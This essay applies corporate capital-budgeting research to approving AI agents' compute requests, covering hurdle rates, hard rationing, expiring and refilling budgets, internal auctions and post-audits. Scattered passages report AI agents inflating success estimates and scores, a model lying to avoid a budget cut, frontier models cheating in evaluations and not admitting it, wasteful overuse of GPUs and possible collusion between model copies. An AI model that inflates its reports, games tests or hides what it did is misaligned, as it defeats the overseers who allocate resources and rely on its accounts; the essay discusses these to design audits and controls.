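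In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) compared results before and after the change. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 38% in 50 earlier public projects and by 5% in 39 transport projects approved after 2003. The British government had aimed for half of its projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used other methods, the target was 70%, and 53% of projects finished within budget.

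These figures probably overstate the benefit. The earlier group was not limited to transport, and Park's data left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. More importantly, a larger budget reduces overruns even if the project costs as much as before. It could also raise the cost, since project teams may, as Park notes, spend the extra money because it is available. This is another reason to return unused credits from agents' grants automatically.

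Experts disagree about whether the method works against deliberate inflation. In Park's account, Flyvbjerg expected it to do little where planners misstate costs for political reasons, while Kahneman thought it would work even then if an independent body checked the forecasts. Park sees the British results as support for Kahneman. But Cantarelli and colleagues cite studies warning that sponsors may submit lower estimates because they know an uplift will follow. An agent that learned its discount might similarly inflate its requests. They find the evidence mixed but favourable overall, and one study of a large Danish project found that the method did not improve cost estimates.

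Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. A broad group, such as all road projects, contains many very different cases, while a narrow group may have too few cases to be reliable. An organisation must likewise choose between an agent's record on all programming tasks and its record on database migrations alone. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* added more cases to each group, which eases the problem. Agents complete projects much faster than governments build railways, so their records can grow more quickly.

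The correction can also rule out good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the correction ruled out some worthwhile projects as well as some that would have lost money. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that making exceptions for projects that look better than the rest of their group can bring the optimism back unless the exceptions rest on objective evidence. For an agent's project, that evidence could be a milestone the project has already passed.

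## Setting the minimum return a request must show

Once the approver has a return it can trust, it has to decide the minimum return it will accept. Firms call this minimum the hurdle rate. The standard advice in finance textbooks is to set it equal to the cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders require for the money they provide, because any project that earns more than this makes the firm more valuable. Yet many firms set their hurdle rate well above their cost of capital, and so reject projects that would have increased their value.

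### Why a firm might refuse a worthwhile project

In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, Antle and Eppen (1985) try to explain why firms give some projects more money than they need, underfund others that would earn more than they cost, and demand returns above the market rate of interest. In their model, a well-designed firm can do all three if its managers have private information.

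Suppose a task is worth 100 credits to an organisation. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 credits, and only the agent knows what it is. The agent benefits from any credits it receives beyond the cost. If the approver pays whatever the agent claims, the agent always claims 100 and the organisation gains nothing, although the average task costs only 50.

The approver can do better by offering a fixed grant *G*. The agent accepts if the task costs no more than *G*, which has a probability of *G*/100, and the organisation then gains 100 − *G*:

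expected gain = (*G* / 100) × (100 − *G*)

The best grant is 50 credits, which gives an expected gain of 25. An approver who knew every task's cost would grant each task exactly its cost and gain 50 on average. Half of the 25-credit difference is slack, because the agent accepts 50 credits for tasks that cost 25 on average. The other half is lost because the organisation turns away every task that costs between 50 and 100. With a larger grant, the organisation would turn away fewer tasks but leave more slack in those it funds.

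Paying 50 credits for something worth 100 amounts to a hurdle rate of 100%. In this example the credits have no other use, so any return above zero would be worth having. The hurdle is high only to limit what the agent can claim.

An approver that knows less about costs has to refuse more good tasks. If it knew the cost was between 40 and 60 credits, its best offer would be 60. The agent would accept every time, and the organisation would gain 40 credits per task without refusing any. Good usage records can therefore reduce the number of good tasks refused.

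The approver also has to stick to its original offer. If an agent turns down 50 credits because its task needs 60, the organisation could still gain 40 by raising the offer to 60. But agents whose tasks need fewer credits would then learn to hold out for 60 too. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment and the Disciplinary Role of Voluntary Capital Rationing* (1997) points out that a high hurdle needs some mechanism to stop the firm from investing more afterwards. Software can apply a hurdle without making exceptions, as long as nobody can easily override it.

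### Does an agent benefit from slack?

Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) explain that in models like this one, self-interested managers benefit from slack at the firm's expense. A manager might use it for a larger staff or an easier year. An AI agent has no obvious use for leftover credits, and the organisation can meter what the agent uses and return the rest to the pool.

With metering, an agent that claims 100 credits for a task costing 30 spends 30 and returns the other 70. The approver can accept every claim up to 100 and gain the full 50 credits on average, so it has no reason to reject the more expensive tasks. An inflated claim does little harm beyond tying up credits while the task runs.

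This works only if the agent stops using resources once it has done what the task needs. The agent that trained all nine optimizers would have had little to return, because it kept its GPUs busy with unnecessary work. A meter would not show that the work was unnecessary, because it measures only use. Some resources are also hard to return. If an engineer keeps an afternoon free for an agent's questions and none arrive, the organisation may not be able to use that time for anything else.

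Metering also doesn't reveal when an agent overstates a task's benefits. Suppose a task costs 60 credits and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The agent states a 75% chance of success, which implies an expected gain of 15 credits. If the real chance is 40%, the organisation should expect to lose 20. The agent requests 60 credits and spends 60, so the usage records show no discrepancy. Where an organisation can meter spending, it should worry less about the claimed cost and more about the claimed chance of success.

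### What happens when claims are free

A hurdle does little to stop agents from overstating their chance of success, because an agent can easily write a higher number. Suppose the hurdle is 30% and two agents each ask for 1,000 credits. One honestly states a return of 20%. The other states 40%, but its project will lose 10% on average. The approver funds the second project and refuses the first, so the organisation loses 100 credits on average instead of gaining 200.

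Raising the minimum return can make this worse. Suppose ten agents ask for 1,000 credits each. Eight honestly report their expected returns, which are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 70%. The other two have projects that lose 10%, but they state whatever return will get them funded.

| Hurdle rate | Honest requests funded | Inflated requests funded | Expected gain in credits | Return on credits spent |
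|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 2,600 | 26% |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 2,300 | 33% |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 1,100 | 28% |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 500 | 17% |

Raising the minimum return excludes only honest requests. A moderate minimum still raises the return on the credits spent, because it removes the weakest honest projects, but a very high one leaves mostly inflated requests. O'Reilly's *WACC and Hurdle Rates*, a guide for practitioners, likewise warns that hurdle rates block projects that would add value and encourage people to inflate their projections.

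Raising the minimum return works if every agent overstates its return by the same amount. AI models differ in how much they overstate, so raising the minimum equally for all of them penalises the more accurate ones. Correcting each agent's estimate based on its track record avoids this.

*Positive hurdle rates without asymmetric information* (Chen and Jiang, 2004) shows that a hurdle can also give managers a reason to investigate their projects, even when they have no private information. Suppose a project is equally likely to return 40% or −20%, so its average return is 10%. With no hurdle, the firm would fund it without further research. With a 20% hurdle, the manager has to find out which return to expect, and the firm funds the project only if the answer is 40%. An organisation can get the same benefit from an agent more directly by requiring a small trial before it considers the agent's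 request.

### How far firms exceed their cost of capital

Survey results differ on how common raised hurdles are. AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports a figure of 38% of organisations, while *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, by Barry, Carlin and colleagues, reports nearly 80% of CFOs. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) surveyed CFOs for *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* and found that firms' hurdle rates averaged about twice their cost of capital. The average rate among the 127 firms was 15.1%, according to a summary by Mante (2017) with the same title.

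Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms with high hurdles tended to have plenty of cash and little debt. These firms were short of qualified managers and staff, so they seem to have passed up profitable projects to keep people free for better ones later. Firms also appeared to raise their hurdles for risks specific to their own business.

For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from managers' conference calls with investors and analysts between 2002 and 2021, and found hurdle rates for 1,284 firms. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while firms put their own cost of capital at 8.4% on average.

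Much of this gap comes from how firms count costs. Many leave some overheads, such as head office's work on a new project, out of their forecasts and raise the hurdle to cover them. Hurdle rates that clearly applied to forecasts that included all overheads averaged 11.5%. That suggests overheads account for more than half of the roughly seven-point gap, though the firms in the two groups may differ in other ways.

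Habit explains some of the rest. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber report that most firms change their hurdle less than once every five years. As the cost of capital fell substantially between 2002 and 2020, the average gap at US firms grew from 3 to 5 percentage points. Many managers defended stable rates as a way to prevent empire-building and keep investment prudent. But the gap grew little at firms with little market power, which suggests that competition makes an excessive hurdle hard to maintain.

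Wood (2026) argues in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* that most of the gap should not be treated as a mistake. A growing firm can raise only so much money over its planning period, because heavy borrowing is risky and shareholders dislike new share issues. If it has more good projects than money, funding one means giving up another. Its hurdle should then equal the return on the best project it has to give up, which can be well above its cost of capital.

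The cash-rich firms in Jagannathan and colleagues' survey seem to contradict this, but Wood argues that well-managed firms hold cash as a cushion and can still face a long-term limit. No one has tested Wood's model on the firm-level data, which other researchers cannot access. Still, both explanations attribute a high hurdle to scarcity, whether of money or people.

Barry and colleagues argue that a hurdle rate can help a firm negotiate prices, which is separate from its use in choosing projects. Rice Business' *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?* explains that managers who want to build a factory can point to the hurdle and tell landowners and suppliers that the project will not go ahead unless prices fall. An agent that asks its own organisation for GPU time has nobody to bargain with in this way. The argument might apply to an agent that buys from outside vendors, since a spending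 limit it cannot change gives it a credible reason to refuse a high price.

### One rate for unequal risks

Most firms use a single hurdle rate for all their projects, even though some are riskier than others. *The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) examines how this affects investment. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $10 at a rate of 10% and $12.50 at a rate of 8%, so a firm that uses 8% for a project risky enough to require 10% overvalues it by 25%. A firm with a single rate will spend too much on risky projects and too little on safe ones.

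The researchers looked for this pattern in US firms that operated in several industries between 1987 and 2007. They measured risk by how strongly share prices in a division's industry moved with the stock market. Smaller divisions did invest more when their industry was riskier than the main division's, even after the researchers accounted for growth opportunities. The effect was weaker where a mistake would have cost more, for example in larger divisions or when the chief executive owned more of the firm.

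Krüger and colleagues also found that a buyer's share price reacted less well to a takeover announcement when the target was in a riskier industry than the buyer's own. The difference was 0.8% of the buyer's market value, or about $16 million per deal. This measures investors' immediate judgement, not how the takeovers turned out. The researchers inferred from firms' behaviour that they used a single rate.

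For agents, the chance that a single project fails is not the risk that matters. The stated return already accounts for that chance, so adding a premium to the hurdle would count it twice. It also largely averages out over many independent projects. If 100 such projects each have a 65% chance of success, between 55 and 75 of them will almost always succeed.

Failures that happen together do not average out. If 100 projects rely on the same model to write database code, one flaw in that model could ruin many of them at once. This shared risk is the closest equivalent to the stock-market risk that Krüger and colleagues measured. A single hurdle rate for all projects would lead the organisation to put too much into projects that share a risk and too little into independent ones. The organisation could set a higher rate for projects that share a risk, depending on how badly it would suffer if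 they all failed.

### Choosing a rate for agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested hurdle rates on AI agents' own requests, so an organisation has to work from the evidence on firms. It can't simply copy firms' rates, because those are returns per year, whereas an agent states a return for a whole project, which may take two days. At 8.4% a year, a request that ties up 1,000 credits for two days would clear the hurdle with a gain of half a credit. The hurdle needs to reflect what else the organisation could do with the same GPUs or staff.

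A starting point is Wood's principle that the hurdle should equal the return on the best alternative use. If the GPUs would otherwise stand idle overnight and cost nothing extra to run, almost any positive return is enough. If using them delays a project that would return 15%, the hurdle should be 15%. The organisation should estimate that project's return from the results of similar projects, because stated returns may be inflated.

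The request should include other costs, such as reviewing it and checking the work. Suppose the approver corrects the chance of success in the running example to 60%, which makes the return 20%. If review and checking cost another 50 credits, the return falls to 14%, just below a 15% hurdle. The same 50 credits would turn a 100-credit project with a 30% return into one that loses 13%. Raising the hurdle for everyone to cover overheads, as many firms do, would charge large projects too much and small ones too little.

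Scarce staff time also needs its own price. Suppose two projects are each worth 1,500 credits and appear to cost 1,000, but one uses only GPUs and the other includes 800 credits of engineers' time. If the engineers are fully booked and their time is worth twice its listed price, the second project costs 1,800 credits and loses 300. Raising the minimum return can't separate the two projects, because both show a 50% return until the approver corrects the price.

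Some finance professionals prefer to account for risk in their forecasts and keep the hurdle steady, according to AFP. They argue that this makes the sources of risk visible and projects easier to compare. For agents, it also prevents double counting. An approver that has already cut an agent's estimate from 75% to 60% to correct for overconfidence should not also raise the hurdle for the same reason.

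The organisation should probably keep the exact minimum return out of the agent's prompt, since GPT-5 inflated its score when it could work out the figure it needed. A refused agent could still find the minimum by refiling with higher numbers, so the software should accept a revised request only with new evidence, such as the result of a trial. The drawback of hiding the minimum is that agents will use tokens on requests that have no chance of approval. Publishing the prices of GPU time and staff time would help them drop the worst ideas without revealing the minimum.

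## Hard rationing: fixing the total and dividing it

Requiring a minimum return screens out weak requests, but it doesn't limit what the organisation spends. If 120 requests for 1,000 credits each meet the minimum, the organisation spends 120,000 credits, and every inflated request that gets through adds another 1,000. Under hard rationing with a total of 40,000 credits, the organisation funds only 40 of the 120. An inflated request can still take credits from a better project, but it can't raise the total.

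Organisations limit agents' resource use in several ways. A cap sets the most that any one task may use, but it doesn't fix the total by itself, since agents can start more tasks. A pool is a fixed amount that requesters compete for. A spending account gives each requester a balance to use without asking, and the organisation tops it up over time.

### What a cap on each task costs

A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents at a wide range of token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on programming benchmarks by about 25%. For about 8% of the institute's own hacking exercises, agents succeeded only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30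 million tokens.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A flat cap of 1 million tokens would therefore stop agents from finishing almost any long task, and long tasks may be the most valuable. An organisation could instead base each cap on the time a person would need, though the relationship is approximate and AISI has tested it only in hacking and programming. Extra tokens help little when an agent can't check its own work. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

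Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured the price of a cap in a controlled experiment. Their agents had to fix a bug in each of 136 short programs, four times over. The cap of 1,532 tokens paid for about two attempts. Some prompts stated the cap, some said nothing about it, and some included an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo. The main model, a small open one called Qwen3-Coder-30B, had these results:

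| Condition | Runs that succeeded | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, but the prompt stated one | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, and the prompt stated it | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and the tokens per success by more than 90%. Which matters more depends on how many tasks are waiting. With a pool of 1 million tokens and an endless queue of such tasks, agents would solve about 850 with the cap and 73 without it. With only 100 tasks in the queue, the same pool would be just about enough to run them all uncapped, and agents would solve 20 fewer with the cap.

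Telling the agent about the cap didn't help. Agents that knew about it did slightly worse than agents that read an irrelevant sentence, though the difference could be due to chance. Under a tighter cap, enough for one attempt, they did 4.2 points worse. Showing agents a running count of their remaining tokens made no difference. Oddly, the irrelevant sentence raised success by 7 points compared with no message, so without this placebo the researchers would have wrongly attributed an improvement to the budget message.

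The result fits Ramp's tests, in which no agent mentioned its budget. But Nabi and colleagues used only small open models and short repairs, and a frontier model on a long task might make better use of the information. For now, an organisation should rely on software, not a sentence in the prompt, to keep an agent within its cap.

### The next credit and the average credit

The same experiment shows how quickly returns can fall. Without the cap, each run used about 9,500 more tokens on average, and 20 more runs in every 100 succeeded. Each additional success therefore took about 47,000 tokens, forty times the average under the cap.

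Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that returns fall more steeply for agents than for people. Broadly, an agent can either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, so an organisation solves many problems cheaply and then gains little from spending more. The note relies more on reasoning than data, and AISI's curves keep rising at high limits, which doesn't seem to fit that pattern. Yet at the $2 to $8 per million tokens that Cohen quoted, the 30 million tokens for the 20-hour exercise would cost $60 to $240, still far less than an expert would charge.

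Cunningham's argument uses elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. An organisation should keep spending until one more credit brings in only one credit of value. At that point:

spending / value = elasticity

Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 and the best level of spending is 1,000 credits, which produces 10,000 credits of value. Doubling the spending would multiply the value by only 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07, so the organisation would spend another 1,000 credits to gain about 720, even though the average return on the first 1,000 is 900%.

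An approver dividing a fixed total should therefore ask what the next credits would add to each project. Suppose two agents each request 1,000 credits and the pool holds only 1,000:

| Project | Value from the first 500 credits | Value from the next 500 | Return on the full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 300 | 80% |
| B | 800 | 700 | 50% |

Project A has the better return, but funding it in full brings in 1,800 credits, while giving each project 500 brings in 2,300. The approver can find the better split only if the agents state what a smaller grant would achieve.

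### Competing for a fixed pool

Scarcity also affects how honest requesters are. In *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts* (Brüggen and Luft, 2011), three participants each proposed a project to an approver who had enough money for one, two or all three. Participants misreported most when the money covered two.

Participants appear to have weighed their discomfort at lying against the odds of getting funded. They could plausibly have exaggerated as much as was credible whenever money was short. Or they could have exaggerated most when it was shortest, because lying then seemed most necessary and most acceptable.

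A simple example shows why this produces a peak in the middle. Suppose a requester's two rivals both exaggerate as far as they can, and the approver picks at random between equal claims:

| Projects the pool can fund | Chance of funding if honest | Chance if exaggerating | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A requester who would give up half the project's value to avoid lying exaggerates only when the pool can fund two.

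An agent with no reluctance to lie would exaggerate whenever it stood to gain, so it would exaggerate just as much when the pool could fund one project as when it could fund two. The theoretical paper *Budget selection when agents compete*, which assumes that lying carries no penalty, predicts that reports become less informative when the pool is small relative to the number of requesters. Tests on models don't settle which pattern to expect. GPT-5 inflated its performance score more often as the stakes rose, as if something held it back when it had less to gain. An organisation could test how scarcity affects an agent's requests by giving copies of the agent the same project and telling each that the pool covers a different share of the requests. Until then, it should expect some exaggeration whenever the pool can't fund everyone.

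A requester may also hold back a weak project in the hope of a better one later. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, tested this in an experiment where the approver could fund only one project. If the approver turned everyone down, all the requesters drew new projects and tried again.

Suppose half of all projects are good. A requester gains 1,000 credits from getting a good project funded and 200 from a weak one, and everyone else is honest. With one rival, a requester who admits to a weak project gets another round only if the rival's project is weak too, which has a 50% chance. Another round is worth 500 credits, because each requester has an even chance of eventually getting a good project funded. Honesty is therefore worth 250 credits. A false claim always beats an admitted weak project and has an even chance against a good one,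 so it wins 75% of the time and is worth 150 credits. With two rivals, honesty is worth about 83 credits and lying about 117.

Participants responded to these incentives, though perhaps less strongly than the theory predicts. They were more honest when they had fewer rivals, when weak projects were worth less and when good projects were rarer. In a version where they repeated the task with new partners, they became less honest over time. This kind of restraint depends on having another chance at the money, which an agent that the organisation starts for a single task does not have.

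### Timing, distrust and collusion

The organisation can decide on requests one by one or collect them and decide on them together. *Cheating on a Budget* (Ruffle and Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches. In groups of four, each member rolled a die in private and claimed that many dollars from a shared pot. Honest claims would add up to $14 on average. The pot held either $24, enough for any set of claims, or $17.

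With the small pot, groups claimed about as much as it held. When members claimed in turn, those who went first often took a lot. The last member often responded by claiming more than was left, apparently in protest, and so received nothing. When members claimed at the same time and their claims totalled more than $17, the computer removed claims at random until the rest fitted within the pot. Fear of losing everything seems to have restrained people, and the payments were more equal. With the large pot, simultaneous claims were also more honest, perhaps because nobody could see and copy a large claim.

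Agents may not care about risk or fairness in the same way, but deciding on requests in batches still lets the approver compare them before dividing the credits. If the approver grants requests as they come in, the credits go to whichever agents file first. Batches make agents wait, so an organisation whose agents finish tasks in minutes might decide every hour and keep a few credits for urgent work.

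Rationing can also offend people. *Reciprocity and honesty in capital budgeting* (Ostermaier, 2016) found that managers who felt distrusted misreported so heavily that they sabotaged profitable investments. They did this less when they had to file a report, because they were reluctant to lie in one. An agent has no obvious reason to take offence, so organisations may avoid this problem when they ration agents' resources.

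The wish to win may carry over more easily from people to AI agents. Dato, Feess and Nieken (2022) found that it made people lie more in contests, and that the harm to rivals did not significantly deter them. It would therefore be sensible to avoid telling agents that the allocation is a competition. GPT-5 was also more willing to lie to avoid a cut, so organisations have reason to be careful when shrinking a pool that existing projects depend on.

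Requesters can also collude against the approver. *When Budget Controls Backfire* (Maussen, Verniest and Waeye, 2025) examines firms that rank managers by how well they meet their cost targets. Such rankings can deter managers from colluding on false reports when there is little competition for funds, but may encourage collusion when there is a lot. Copies of one model might not need to communicate to collude, since the same reasoning could lead them all to the same inflated figure.

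### Budgets that expire

Many firms avoid arguing over every expense by giving each manager a yearly budget. Laboratory evidence suggests that this can reduce slack, compared with asking managers to report their costs under a limit that head office may later raise. But the yearly deadline causes other problems.

In *On a Spending Spree*, Décaire and Sosyura tracked about $608 billion of advertising spending by 539 firms from 2010 to 2019. When managers had a surplus compared with the previous year's spending, they spent 44% more in the last month of the budget year. The average manager spent 88% of the surplus that remained four weeks before the deadline. Managers who left money unspent tended to get less the next year. Managers who ran out early cut their spending by 46% in the final month, whatever opportunities they had.

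The late advertising produced fewer sales, and more of it brought in less than it cost. When a firm moved the end of its budget year, the poor results moved too, so seasonal demand can't explain them. The poor results disappeared if the deadline fell during the weeks when television networks sell their best slots for the coming year. Managers seem to have wasted money because they had to spend it when there was little worth buying.

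Government agencies do the same. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the year as in an average week. Their year-end IT projects also had much lower quality ratings.

A monthly token allowance that expires could lead to the same waste. Agents pay little attention to their budgets, so they may not rush to use it, but the employees who direct them may if they expect an unused allowance to shrink. An allowance can also run out too early, even when no one has a motive to rush. An agent that uses up its 10,000 credits by the 20th can't start a project on the 25th that would return 50%, even if other agents have credits they don't need.

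An organisation can avoid much of this by letting unused credits carry over and by not basing next month's allowance on this month's use. However, unused GPU time can't be saved for later, so if the agents all spend their saved credits in the same week, there won't be enough GPUs.

### Accounts that refill

Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, worked out a better arrangement for a firm whose managers enjoy spending. In the model, projects arrive at random, and only the manager can see how good they are. Before funding a project, head office can pay for an audit that reveals its quality.

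Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is a spending account for small projects and separate funding for large ones. An organisation might give an agent an account of 5,000 credits, add 500 a week, and treat projects above 2,000 as large. The agent can spend 600 credits on a small project without asking, which leaves 4,400. If a project needs 3,000, the agent refers it to the approver for an audit. If the audit confirms the need, the approver provides the full 3,000 and the account stays at 4,400. If the audit finds that the project does not justify more than 2,000, the account drops to zero.

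The account works because a manager who spends more today has less to spend later. It refills at a rate that offsets the manager's impatience, so the manager gains nothing by spending early and may as well choose what is best for the firm. For a large project, this restraint does too much harm, because a single purchase could leave the division unable to fund good small projects for a long time. An audit costs the same whatever the size of the project, so above a certain size the firm does better to audit, even if the account holds enough money. Once an audit has confirmed the project, the firm has no reason to charge the account as well.

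This design also discourages managers from splitting a large project into small ones to avoid scrutiny, since each part would reduce the balance. The account stops refilling at a ceiling, which limits hoarding. In a version of the model where head office can observe results, the refill also depends on the manager's performance.

Managers draw on an account carefully because they want enough left for future projects. An agent that starts each task afresh has no such reason to save and might empty the account on its first project. The organisation could instead give the account to a team or a long-running project, and tell the agent what else the balance has to cover. Even if that doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the balance limits how much it can waste before someone checks.

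The penalty needs more adjustment. In Malenko's basic model, the audit is always right and the manager knows the project's quality, so only a liar would lose the account. But agents often overestimate their projects without meaning to. Emptying the account after every failed audit would punish honest mistakes as severely as deliberate exaggeration, so a smaller deduction would be safer unless the organisation has evidence that the agent knew its estimate was too high.

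### Buying compute on an internal market

An organisation can let requesters bid for resources instead of judging their requests. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment of this kind at Google. The company gave its engineering teams budget dollars and let them buy, sell and trade processors, memory and disk space in its data centres. Each team stated what it wanted and the most it would pay.

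A program then ran a clock auction, in which the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. Suppose 100 GPU-hours are for sale at a starting price of 5 credits each. One agent wants 60 and will pay up to 12 credits each, another wants 40 and will pay up to 8, and a third wants 40 and will pay up to 6. Together they want 140, so the price rises. When it passes 6 credits, the third agent drops out and demand equals supply. The other two agents both pay just over 6 credits per GPU-hour. At Google, the starting price was higher in crowded clusters, to encourage teams to move elsewhere.

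Google had run six auctions by the time Stokely and colleagues wrote their paper. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved to cheaper ones, while others paid a large premium to stay because rebuilding their software would have cost more. Head office would have struggled to estimate the cost of rebuilding for every team.

A market makes exaggeration expensive because teams have to pay for what they get. But part of the problem moves to budgeting, since the organisation still has to decide how many budget dollars each team receives. Google's teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and the company redesigned its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating. Over three auctions, the typical gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. By then teams were bidding close to the expected price, so their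 bids were a less reliable guide to what the resources were worth to them.

Shneidman, Ng and colleagues noted in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers proposed new markets of this kind every few years, but that the idea had not caught on. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* gives one reason. In two working auctions for shared research computers, some users were unwilling or unable to accept the uncertainty of bidding. The researchers let these users buy immediately at a higher price. They also proposed a tax on saved credits to address the problems that saving caused.

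Agents can bid at any hour without inconvenience, which removes one obstacle to bidding. They still need an incentive to consider the price. An agent rewarded only for finishing its current task would bid its whole balance if that improved its chances, just as it would empty a spending account.

### Dividing a grant among sub-agents

An agent often splits its work among other agents, and without a shared limit the costs can multiply. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two of a system's four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, producing a bill of $47,000.

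Ye and Tan require that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's grant. The parent can divide the grant equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or according to what the sub-agents request, with a limit on each request. It keeps 10% to 15% in reserve, and any unused budget returns to the shared pool. For example, a parent with a grant of 1,000 credits could reserve 100 and give three sub-agents 300 each. If one finishes after using 180, the parent has 220 credits available for the other two.

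In a test on 50 research topics, the total stayed within the parent's budget every time, but one sub-agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count a call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't cut short one that uses too many. Nabi and colleagues reduced this risk by blocking any call whose expected input, plus 512 tokens for the reply, would take the agent over its limit.

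In another test, Ye and Tan gave pairs of coding agents a token budget and at most three rounds of revision. The comparison group was allowed six rounds and had no token limit. The limits cut token use by 90%, while the success rate fell from 60% to 53%. That fall could be due to chance, but with only 70 problems, the test could easily have failed to detect a real drop.

A parent agent that divides its grant according to its sub-agents' requests becomes an approver, with the same difficulty in telling a good estimate from an inflated one. Padding can also build up from level to level. If the sub-agents ask for 20% more than they need and the parent adds 20% to their total, the parent requests 1,440 credits for a project that needs 1,000.

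## Checking afterwards whether the promise was kept

A fixed total limits the resources that inflated requests can use up, but an organisation still needs post-audits to find out which estimates were too high. Post-audits can work faster on AI agents than on managers because many agents' projects end within days.

### From the frozen estimate to the comparison

The organisation starts by saving a fixed record of the estimate when the approver grants the request. The record should include the stated chance of success, the cost range and the test for the deliverable, along with the model version, the prompt and the files the agent had read. Without this record, the agent, or the employee directing it, can later present whatever the project produced as its original goal. If the agent gets an extension, the organisation records the new estimate separately and leaves the old record unchanged.

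The organisation then picks projects at random to audit. Auditing only failures makes every agent look overconfident, and auditing only large projects gives users a reason to put inflated claims in small ones. Picking the projects after the work has finished helps, because nobody knows during a project whether it will be audited.

The auditor has to measure the outcome independently, by running the agreed test and taking the cost from usage records, because asking the agent isn't enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Its hacking tests ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for these tests from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models also failed to acknowledge what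 they had done, according to CyberScoop, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

Comparing estimates with outcomes takes more than one project. Suppose the auditor checks ten projects that an agent rated at 75%. If their true chance of success is *p*, the probability that four or fewer succeed is:

Σ C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), adding up *k* = 0 to 4

If projects rated 75% likely to succeed really do succeed that often, the chance of four or fewer successes in ten is about 2%. If their true chance of success is 35%, it is about 75%, so four successes out of ten would be strong evidence that the estimates are too high. Twenty projects give a stronger test, because the chance of ten or fewer successes is 1.4% at a true rate of 75% and 95% at a true rate of 35%. Smaller errors take many more projects to detect. If the true rate is 60%, the organisation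 needs about 60 audits for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level.

The 2% matters when an organisation checks many set-ups (combinations of a model, a prompt and tools). Among 50 honest set-ups, about one would fail the ten-project test through bad luck. Honest agents also fall somewhat short of their forecasts whenever the approver funds the highest forecasts, so the auditor should not suspect dishonesty from a modest gap alone.

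An organisation can restore the files as they stood at approval and have an agent run the same project ten times, which it could never do with a manager. The same arithmetic then tests a single estimate instead of an average. Ten runs cost ten times as much, so this suits small projects, and it fails where the result depends on customers or anything else that can't be reset.

The last step is to act on any gap between the agent's estimate and the actual result, either by correcting its later estimates or by imposing a penalty. Correction works whether the agent made an honest error or inflated its estimate, but a penalty is hard to justify if the error was honest.

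### Getting by with fewer audits

Audits take time, so economists have asked how an organisation can get honest requests without checking all of them. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains a common arrangement in firms as an answer to this problem. Head office gives each division a spending limit, and a manager who asks for more faces some chance of an audit.

Suppose agents' projects need either 500 or 1,000 credits, and each agent wants as many credits as it can get. An agent that asks for more than the basic limit faces an audit with probability *q*, and gets nothing if the audit exposes a false claim. If the organisation wants every project to get exactly what it needs, an agent with a small project must prefer a certain 500 to a gamble on 1,000:

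1,000 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 500, so *q* must be at least 50%

Now suppose the organisation gives 600 credits to agents that don't ask for more, and only 800 to those that ask but aren't audited. Agents whose audits confirm the need still get 1,000.

800 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 600, so *q* must be at least 25%

The organisation has halved its audits, but in exchange it gives small projects 100 credits too many and unaudited large projects 200 too few. Harris and Raviv draw the more general conclusion that divisions invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't.

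These audits take place before the money goes out, so head office can withhold it. A post-audit takes place afterwards, so it deters inflated requests only if a penalty follows.

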